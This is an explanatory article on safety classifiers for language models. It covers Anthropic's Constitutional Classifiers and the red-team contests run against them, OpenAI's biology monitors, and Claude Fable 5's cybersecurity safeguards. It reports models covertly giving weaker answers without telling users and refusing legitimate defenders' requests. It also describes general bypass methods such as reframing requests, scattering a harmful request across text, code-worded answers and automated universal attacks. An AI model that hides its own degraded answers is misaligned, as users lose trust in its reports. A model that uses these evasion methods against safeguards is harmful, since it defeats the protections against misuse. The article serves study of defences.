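# Classifier safeguards on language models: how they hold up against reframed requests, and whether bypasses carry over to weaker models

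## What a safety classifier does and what counts as a bypass

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main language model and often a smaller AI model itself, that checks the requests going in or the answers coming out and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The most capable language models can find security flaws in software and write code that attacks them, and classifiers are one of the main tools developers use to try to keep that ability from people who would misuse it. A bypass, which most of the literature calls a "jailbreak", is a way of prompting that gets an answer the safeguards should have stopped.

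Developers also train the main model itself to decline dangerous requests, and users easily confuse these refusals with classifier blocks because the two look much the same from the outside. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, distinguishes a classifier block, which carries a label for the subject that triggered it, such as "cyber", from a refusal by the model itself. Evidence about one does not automatically hold for the other, and some of the best-known studies of refusals in cybersecurity measured only the models' own behavior.

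### One request, from input to answer

When a programmer uploads a file of code to Claude Fable 5, a model that the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, and asks for help with it, the first check covers the file as well as the typed request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block.

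If the input passes, the model starts to write and the checking continues. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that a purpose-trained classifier can check an answer while the model is still writing it and intervene partway through. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, tells programmers to treat any text left by a mid-answer block as incomplete.

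In Anthropic's own apps, the system by default passes a blocked request to a less capable fallback model, which answers instead. For offensive cybersecurity requests, the fallback model is Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice about the switch. Companies that use the model through its API have to turn on the fallback themselves; otherwise, the request ends in a refusal. The fallback model has safeguards too, and if it also declines, the user gets no answer. A few kinds of request never go to a fallback model, including attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

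Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what it judges that model can do, so Opus 4.8 is allowed to answer some requests that Fable 5 is not.

Classifiers are also only one part of a layered defence, in which several imperfect safeguards catch what others miss. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a defence for a rival developer's model. The defence combines training the model to refuse, classifiers around it, and a search for misuse after the fact. The model may still refuse a prompt that gets past a classifier.

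### The threshold and its two errors

Many classifiers produce a score, roughly the probability that a text is harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks the text. Wherever the threshold is set, the classifier will make two kinds of mistakes. It will block or flag some harmless requests (false positives) and let some harmful ones through (false negatives).

Engineers measure the two with a pair of ratios:

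- recall = harmful requests blocked ÷ all harmful requests
- precision = harmful requests blocked ÷ all requests blocked

Recall and precision trade off against each other, as an invented example shows. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful. With a high threshold, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, which gives a recall of 90% and a precision of about 8%. When the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, so recall rises to 99% and precision falls to about 2%. The change stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks 4,000 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks can be harmless.

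Anthropic makes this trade-off deliberately, by having the classifier block a band of requests that are probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much wider than at any earlier launch, and said it knew that users would find this frustrating. The margin also limits the harm from small bypasses, because someone who finds a wording that gets slightly past the boundary will usually still be among the probably harmless requests, well short of the dangerous ones.

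Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones. At launch, for example, the biology safeguards on Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define allowed and restricted content, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related hand-overs fell by about 85%. Anthropic also verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no figure for how much of that content now gets through, which makes the fall in false positives hard to interpret.

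### Why cybersecurity is hard to classify

Understanding the cases in this field requires four terms. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that a threat source could exploit or trigger, according to the *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards institute. A CVE is an entry in a public list of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identification number, a description and at least one public reference, according to NIST's *common vulnerabilities and exposures (CVE)*. NIST's *patch* entry describes a patch as a "repair job" for a piece of software. IEEE's *Exploit* describes an exploit as code, data or a series of commands that takes advantage of a vulnerability to make a system do something it should not.

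A software maintainer has to find a vulnerability before writing a patch, and an attacker has to find it before writing an exploit. Finding vulnerabilities is therefore "dual use", which here means useful to both defenders and attackers. Patches can be dual use too, since attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying one, as Anthropic points out in a later post on Fable 5's safeguards.

The difference between helping a defender and helping an attacker is a matter of degree. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Scanning a private codebase for well-known types of flaw is a minimal contribution. If the model also writes an exploit for what it finds, the contribution is meaningful, and if it then finds targets and runs the exploit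 against them, it has carried out nearly the whole attack.

Anthropic divides the same range into four categories. It prohibits ransomware and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" includes penetration testing (an authorised mock attack) and exploit development, which security professionals do every day. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways of checking this. "Low-risk dual use" is mostly defensive, but much of it falls within the safety margin. Debugging, log analysis and patch management count as benign.

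Under this scheme, finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other widely available models could also find it, and high-risk otherwise. This is hard to determine from the request alone, because nobody yet knows what is wrong with the code. The boundary between the two categories also shifts whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Users who say they are authorised can be refused more often than those who don't. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of those without them. When students stated that they were authorised, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with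 11.6% when they did not. When the researchers removed the statement and tried the same tasks again, the rate fell to 13.7%. One explanation they offer is that attackers make the same claim, so models have learned to associate it with attacks.

The study tested models from 2024 and counted vague answers as well as outright refusals. The refusals also came from the models themselves, not from a separate classifier. The study's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often today's classifiers go wrong. The overlap in vocabulary is a more durable finding because it comes from the work itself rather than from any particular model.

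### Reframing a request and disguising it

Request reframing means asking in plain wording for much the same information, but under a different stated purpose or as a different task. Disguise keeps the request's meaning but uses odd spelling or some form of encoding to stop the classifier from recognising it. Once a system has undone the disguise, a harmful request looks harmful again. A reframed request has no disguise to undo, so the classifier has to decide whether the answer would be dangerous whatever reason the user gives.

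Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, wrote two requests that differed only in their preamble. Both asked for the same actions on a cloud storage account, including collecting files likely to hold passwords and deleting logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. The researchers conclude that a safeguard cannot reliably infer intent from a request and should instead be based on the request's technical content: how far it would advance an attack, how much damage could follow, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

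This works well when a user changes the stated purpose of a request, but less well when the user changes the task, because the technical content then changes too. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 began with a change of task, when researchers at Amazon asked the model for a fix instead of a security review, which would have been blocked. Splitting a job into small, innocent-looking requests causes a similar problem, and Linder and colleagues accept that rating requests one at a time will miss it.

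Reframing a request is not a sign of bad faith. Anthropic advises users to edit a blocked message and try again. A defender might do this after a false positive, and an attacker might do it after a correct block. If the classifier blocks both original requests by design and the edited versions get through, both people have, strictly speaking, bypassed it. Counting bypasses is therefore not very informative unless someone also grades them.

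### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic grades bypasses by what they get the model to answer. A minor bypass gets a request past the classifier but stays within the safety margin or the ambiguous area next to it, without reaching the core behaviours the developer wants to prevent. A narrow harmful bypass reaches only one of those behaviours. Anthropic considers its severity typically low to moderate, because an attacker who can get help with only a single step is still limited. A universal bypass uses one technique to unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours, and developers worry about this kind most.

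*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, instead divides bypasses into universal and non-universal, and treats the danger of the unlocked content as a separate question. Its definition of "universal" is also broader, since it can cover requests in unrelated domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic used a more concrete rule in a test of prototype classifiers, with results published in 2025. To count as universal, a bypass had to get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions on a list in detail. An announcement that nobody has found a universal bypass can therefore mean different things, depending on the definition.

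"Minor" is the label most open to dispute. An outsider who has the technique can test how broadly it works by trying it on other requests. It is harder to establish whether the answer was harmless, and the developer that set the safety margin also decides whether a bypass stayed within it. To check this independently, an outsider would need the answer itself and some idea of what people could already get elsewhere.

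### Bypass transfer and output replication

Public debate often confuses whether a bypass also works on other models with whether those models can provide the same content. Suppose a pharmacy sells a cough syrup only on prescription, and a customer gets a bottle by telling the pharmacist a story. If the same story works on the pharmacist across the road, the trick has transferred. If the shop across the road simply sells the same syrup, the customer can get it there too, and it may well be on an open shelf where no story is necessary.

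Bypass transfer means that the same reframed request also gets past another model's safeguards. Output replication means that another model produces the same result, whether or not it needs a bypass. Either can occur without the other. A reframed request may get past a weaker model's safeguards but produce a useless answer. A model with no safeguards on the subject can replicate the output, but there is nothing to bypass.

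Transfer and replication also matter for different decisions. Transfer points to a weakness that several developers share and may each have to fix. The matched requests of Linder and colleagues are evidence of transfer, although they tested models' refusals rather than separate classifiers. CNAS recommends that the US government try every newly reported bypass on models from across the industry, which would test for transfer directly. Replication matters for judging capability gain, which is how much a bypass lets a user do beyond what available tools already allow. If a free and much weaker model gives the same answer, an attacker has gained little by tricking the strong one. Anthropic defended Fable 5 on this ground in June 2026, reporting that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It did not report whether Amazon's technique had been necessary, or had worked, on any of those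 models.

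## Constitutional Classifiers: how Anthropic built and tested the method

Most public knowledge about how a developer builds a safety classifier comes from two Anthropic papers on a single method. *Constitutional Classifiers* described the method in January 2025, and *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reworked much of the design a year later. The red-team tests in both papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cybersecurity. This matters for the later disputes because a request about nerve agents has fewer innocent explanations than a request about a software bug.

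### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, that sets out which kinds of content the classifier should allow and which it should block. To take Anthropic's own example, recipes for mustard are fine and recipes for mustard gas are not. The main use of the rules is to produce training examples:

1. A language model without any training to refuse writes requests in every allowed and forbidden category, and then writes answers to them.
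2. Another language model filters out cases where the first one refused by accident.
3. Anthropic translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known bypasses, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms.
4. A language model that has been given descriptions of known bypass techniques writes new attacks, which go into the training data too.

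Anthropic also adds harmless queries from contractors to reduce false positives. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate fresh examples without collecting data by hand. The list of allowed content needs as much care as the list of forbidden content, since vague exceptions lead to needless blocks.

The 2025 system had two classifiers, both language models retrained for the task. One read the request, and the other read the answer as the main model wrote it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

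A weakness of stopping an answer midway is that the user has already seen the first part. Anthropic checked 10,000 answers to attempted bypasses and found that 117 of them, or about 1.2%, already contained harmful information when the output classifier stopped them.

### The prototype and its red-teamers

Red-teaming means authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to find their weaknesses. For the prototype, Anthropic ran it as a paid contest through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and an estimated 183 actively took part. They attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, protected by the prototype classifiers.

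Each participant had the same ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for one technique that got answers to all of them. Another language model graded the answers against a checklist of the details that an unguarded model typically gives. An answer counted if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

Nobody won the top prize. Of 113 submitted reports, nine answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard and none answered all ten. When Anthropic required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best report answered five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Anthropic estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

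Six answers out of ten may sound like a leaky defence. Anthropic's argument is that making a weapon takes many steps and a non-expert has to get all of them right. Its illustrative model gives a person a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a partial one. If the best red-teamer gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail the other 40%, the chance of completing any one step is

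0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over ten steps, that comes to 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model. Over thirty steps, it is about 0.04%, compared with 21%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, and Anthropic concedes that real people can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes. It also fits a long laboratory process much better than hacking, where one good answer, such as the location of an unknown vulnerability, may give an attacker most of what they lacked.

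A programming error made one report look like a universal bypass at first. The error had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the text. Anthropic excluded the report because the classifier had worked, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, although an attacker would still have received the text. The 2026 paper therefore lists reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

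The prototype was also unusable as a product. Anthropic had set its thresholds for maximum robustness, so it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and it was expensive to run. The contest showed that a very strict classifier can withstand a great deal of effort to break it, but left open whether a classifier practical enough to use in a product could do the same.

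### What the successful red-teamers did

The contest produced some early evidence on reframing. In the highest-scoring reports, participants mostly relied on rewording a harmful question to sound harmless and on drawing out very long answers that picked up checklist points through their length. No successful attempt used the well-known universal techniques that keep the harmful request explicit.

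Anthropic concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, and a follow-up test gives this some support. The company ran a 10% sample of the contest's queries on several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a qualifying answer only about 16% of the time, which Anthropic attributes to participants having changed what the questions meant. The rate was 14% for a model trained to refuse, 2% when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

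So rewording a question about chemical weapons to sound innocent often turned it into a different question from the one the person needed answered. It is doubtful that the same holds in cybersecurity, because a request to repair a piece of code sounds innocent, and a good answer can still reveal where the vulnerability is. Anthropic also admits that its checklist had trouble separating general knowledge from usable instructions, so the contest results don't show how much the answers to reworded questions gave away.

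### A cheaper version and a public challenge

For the second half of the 2025 paper, Anthropic built a more practical system to block chemical-weapons content. It used smaller models as classifiers, expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. Of 10,000 machine-generated bypass attempts, 86% succeeded against a model with only its refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were added.

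In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The effect was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline.

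Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have updated them on a live service. Participants also learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The second difference matters less in cybersecurity, where people can often run code to see whether it works.

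### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic reported in the second paper that further testing had revealed two broad weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request across a longer, harmless text and have the model reassemble them. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, for instance with code words, so that the output classifier did not flag it.

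Both weaknesses came from checking the prompt and the response separately. The output classifier was given only the response, so it could miss harmful content whose meaning depended on the prompt, such as a code word the prompt had defined.

Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the request alone, then checks the answer together with the request, in small batches of tokens as the model writes. This lets it connect a code word to its meaning. If it misses a request scattered in pieces, it may still catch it in the answer, because the model often reassembles the pieces there in a way that resembles a cipher, and Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block ciphers. Anthropic used its standard input classifier for this, with no special training, and ran it on the answers as well.

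To compare the systems, Anthropic counted "high-risk" bypasses, meaning those that drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by slightly more than half. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and finding them took 27 hours on average. Only one bypass of the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and finding it took 100 hours.

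These counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still do this well by luck about one time in four. The case for it depends more on the mechanism than on the numbers, because it receives information that the old output classifier lacked, and the attacks relied on that information being missing.

The same reasoning shows that it helps less with reframed requests, where neither the request nor the response has a hidden meaning that the other could reveal. Suppose a maintainer uploads some code, asks for a repair, and gets one along with an explanation of the fault. The exchange would look the same if the person wanted the explanation in order to attack systems still running the old code. The two people differ in their permission, their plans and what they do next, none of which appears in the text.

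Reading one exchange more carefully doesn't help much when a task is split across several exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a rival model, lists this as a cybersecurity threat, with the steps spread across different sessions, accounts and tools.

### Sending only suspicious traffic to the expensive check

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair because a larger model now processed the answers. To reduce this, Anthropic used a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks everything and passes only what it flags to a second classifier that uses more compute. A flag at the first stage doesn't block anything, so the first classifier can flag things wrongly fairly often without the user noticing.

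If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share p of the traffic goes on to the second, then

average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose the lighter check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the heavier one uses 3, and the system escalates 10% of exchanges to the heavier check. These proportions are close to those Anthropic reports. For 1,000 exchanges, the cascade uses 1,000 + 100 × 3 = 1,300 units, 57% less than the 3,000 needed to run the heavier check on everything. The lighter check accounts for 1,000 of the 1,300 units, or 77%, which matches the share in Anthropic's paper.

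The cascade misses any attack that the first stage does not flag, because only flagged exchanges reach the second stage. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 93% (0.98 × 0.95). Even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 98%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data.

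The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. An updated and better-optimised second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, so only part of the saving came from using two stages. Red-teamers found five high-risk bypasses in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as before, and none of the five got fully detailed answers to every question. However, according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the contest did find universal bypasses for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

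### Probing the model's own activations

With the cheap check taking up three-quarters of the bill, further savings had to come from there. A language model produces large sets of numbers, called activations, at each step as it processes text, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

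probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations at a given token, w for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already processed the text. In Anthropic's worked example, which uses two of Google's open models, a probe on the larger model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the smaller model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

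A simple probe of this kind made too many mistakes, so Anthropic changed its training in two ways. First, it averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger a block. Second, it gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This addressed a problem with the labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph even if only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one-half for that shared opening, while the new weighting let it score the opening as harmless.

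Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of ordinary chats. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe that used all the model's layers. It beat the lower-compute classifier from the cascade and almost matched the higher-compute one, though it flagged more harmless science questions.

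The best results came from combining the probe with a separate classifier. Averaging their scores worked better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores on attacks were less correlated with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. OpenAI also gives less correlated failures as its reason for training GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training its classifiers.

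Anthropic also argues in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, its plain-language account of the work, that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's activations than over its final text. This is plausible for disguised answers, but it is less clear why the activations would indicate harm when a reframed request makes the task look like routine work.

### The production system and its results

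The final design runs the probe first. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which usually means a system scores live traffic without acting on it.

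The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In the units of the earlier example, with the first stage now almost free, 1,000 exchanges cost 55 × 3 = 165 units instead of 1,300. That is close to the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports. The company's four systems compare as follows:

| System | Running cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk bypasses found | Bypasses per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
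|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost figures compare the new classifiers with the old ones, not with the language model they protect. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 version added 23.7% on an earlier model. This reduction is the clearest gain in the paper, and it makes checking every exchange affordable.

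Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but this overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was a statistically insignificant rise in a small sample, and when Anthropic rebuilt the old design for the second paper, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Against that baseline, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused somewhat more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% also covers everything the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. It is an average of one query in 2,000 across all of the model's users, most of whom never ask about pathogens or toxins, so a biologist could be refused much more often without changing it noticeably.

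Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk bypass, after 30 hours, and no technique that answered all eight questions even at the half-detail standard. One success is too few to show that the final system is stronger than the cascade. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the earlier and later contests, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable. It is safer to conclude that Anthropic greatly reduced the computation required without any visible loss of robustness.

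### OpenAI's two-tier system for biology

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a similar structure with two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of biological risk the text belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system covers all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning versions and scans users' messages, GPT-5's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

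At the first stage, Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm, while OpenAI's classifier checks only the topic. A topic filter should be harder to get around by changing the stated purpose, because a question about a virus is still about biology whatever reason the user gives. But it also sends all biology students' homework to the second tier. A comparable filter for cybersecurity might have to escalate a large part of all programming work.

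OpenAI published the error rates of both tiers, using the measures of recall and precision:

| Tier | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The company accepted lower precision to get high recall, and acknowledged that the system would sometimes block safe uses. Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80%, but this is not an estimate of how much the system catches in practice. OpenAI tested the second tier on deliberately hard examples, including bypasses that had worked against an earlier version.

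OpenAI also hired 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology, who reported 46 possible bypasses in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information specific enough to be of practical use for a weapon, and says its monitor would have blocked those three. FAR.AI, a research organisation that spent 80 hours on the system, found a potential way past all the layers, but it made the answers substantially worse.

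### Later attacks and the quality of the answers

Anthropic had noticed the same loss of quality. In the 2026 paper, it measured how two bypasses of the old classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The model got 74.2% right under normal conditions, 49% with one bypass and 32.3% with the other. Getting past the classifier is therefore less useful to an attacker if the chemistry in the answer is muddled. Anthropic warned against relying on this, since the gap between 49% and 32.3% suggested that someone would find a bypass that reduces accuracy less.

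Researchers did so within months. In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced a fully automated method for producing universal bypasses, which it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) then measured how much bypasses degrade the models' answers. On 25 harmful biology requests, the automated method got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time on three models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with less than 5% loss of capability. No other bypass in the study combined a high success rate with such a small loss on all three models.

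Anthropic's statement that no red-teamer had found a universal bypass was therefore accurate for its own contest in January 2026 but soon out of date. The later study scored exchanges with the classifier alone, so its figures exclude other defenses, such as banning accounts that are repeatedly flagged. It also concerns a well-resourced adversary running an automated search, a very different case from a programmer rephrasing a request in plain English.

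## The safeguards Claude Fable 5 was released with

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with what the company called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it, starting with those in Project Glasswing. Since April, Anthropic had used that programme to give a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class. Anthropic had held back a general release until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

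### What the fallback to Opus 4.8 withholds

When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers triggered consistently in every test of cyber ability. What the safeguards withhold is therefore the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and this varies a great deal by task:

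| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known vulnerability from a general description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw that crashes fully patched open-source software | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Progress towards a full exploit of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Write a working exploit for known flaws in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 nearly matches the stronger model when someone has already described the flaw, but falls far behind at turning a flaw into a working attack. A bypass that gets Fable 5 to point out flaws will therefore usually help an attacker less than one that gets it to write exploits. The Firefox figures overstate the danger to ordinary users because the test left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other protections. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 on simulated networks and judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it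 was inside them.

Opus 4.8 wrote a working Firefox exploit in about 22 of 250 trials, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) overstates the case when it says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. The fallback limits an attacker to what Opus 4.8 can do and what its own, looser safeguards allow.

The classifiers also need some evidence before they act. They flagged 407 of 410 runs of the Chrome test, but after 27 turns on average. Anthropic gives no figure for how far the model had got by then. According to Anthropic's launch post, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a different set of tests. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those tests.

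In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. That figure averages over all users, and some programming work triggered the safeguards far more often. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside attempts to evaluate the model, shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test.

### Training, classifiers, access and later review

Anthropic lists four layers of defence: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring, which means reviewing usage after the fact.

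Safety training can help when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what its earlier answers added up to. This is a single example from outside cybersecurity, so it is little evidence of how reliably the model would notice a hacking task split up the same way.

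The cyber classifiers follow the design of Anthropic's latest system for weapons-related questions, a probe backed by a separate classifier. To train them, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the bypasses it was most concerned about, and added attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model carries out many steps with software tools, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

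Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a rival on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic at first hid the restriction on frontier AI work. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After AI researchers protested, it apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback.

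Anthropic uses access controls to give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. If Fable 5 blocks a security professional's work, Anthropic directs them to Opus 4.8 through the Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 instead, and Anthropic planned to let more security organisations apply for access to it. Anthropic also planned a similar programme for biologists, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

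Anthropic began storing prompts and answers from both models for at least 30 days, including when customers use the models through another company's cloud service, so that it could review them later. According to Anthropic's policy page *Covered Models*, some misuse can only be detected across many requests, and automated systems check the stored text for harmful content. The company promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time a staff member looked at it. It deletes the text after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it longer.

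The new rule applied to business customers, some of whom had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists consumer plans as unaffected. Customers objected, and according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, Anthropic responded with an alternative that it says gives them the same privacy as zero retention.

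Monitoring is most useful against someone who has to send many requests, such as an attacker using a universal bypass on one target after another. Anthropic's stated goal was to make such bypasses slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Monitoring helps less against someone who needs only one answer, because they already have it by the time a reviewer looks.

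### The four categories of cyber use

Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
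| Benign | Debugging; fixing a vulnerability someone has already identified | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic published this list only after Fable 5 returned to service in July, by which time it had retrained the classifiers in response to the Amazon report. The list describes how the company intended the retrained classifiers to behave. It is good evidence of the general policy but may not match the launch version in every detail.

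Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits, including methods of evading security software. It blocks these anyway because they could do a lot of harm and are often used in real attacks.

Taking malware (malicious software) apart to see how it works counts as benign, but debugging it is prohibited. An analyst may do something close to both, such as repairing a damaged sample so that it will run in a laboratory. If a classifier is given only the repair, it has little evidence that the work is research.

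### When finding a vulnerability counts as dangerous

Finding vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use category, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw.

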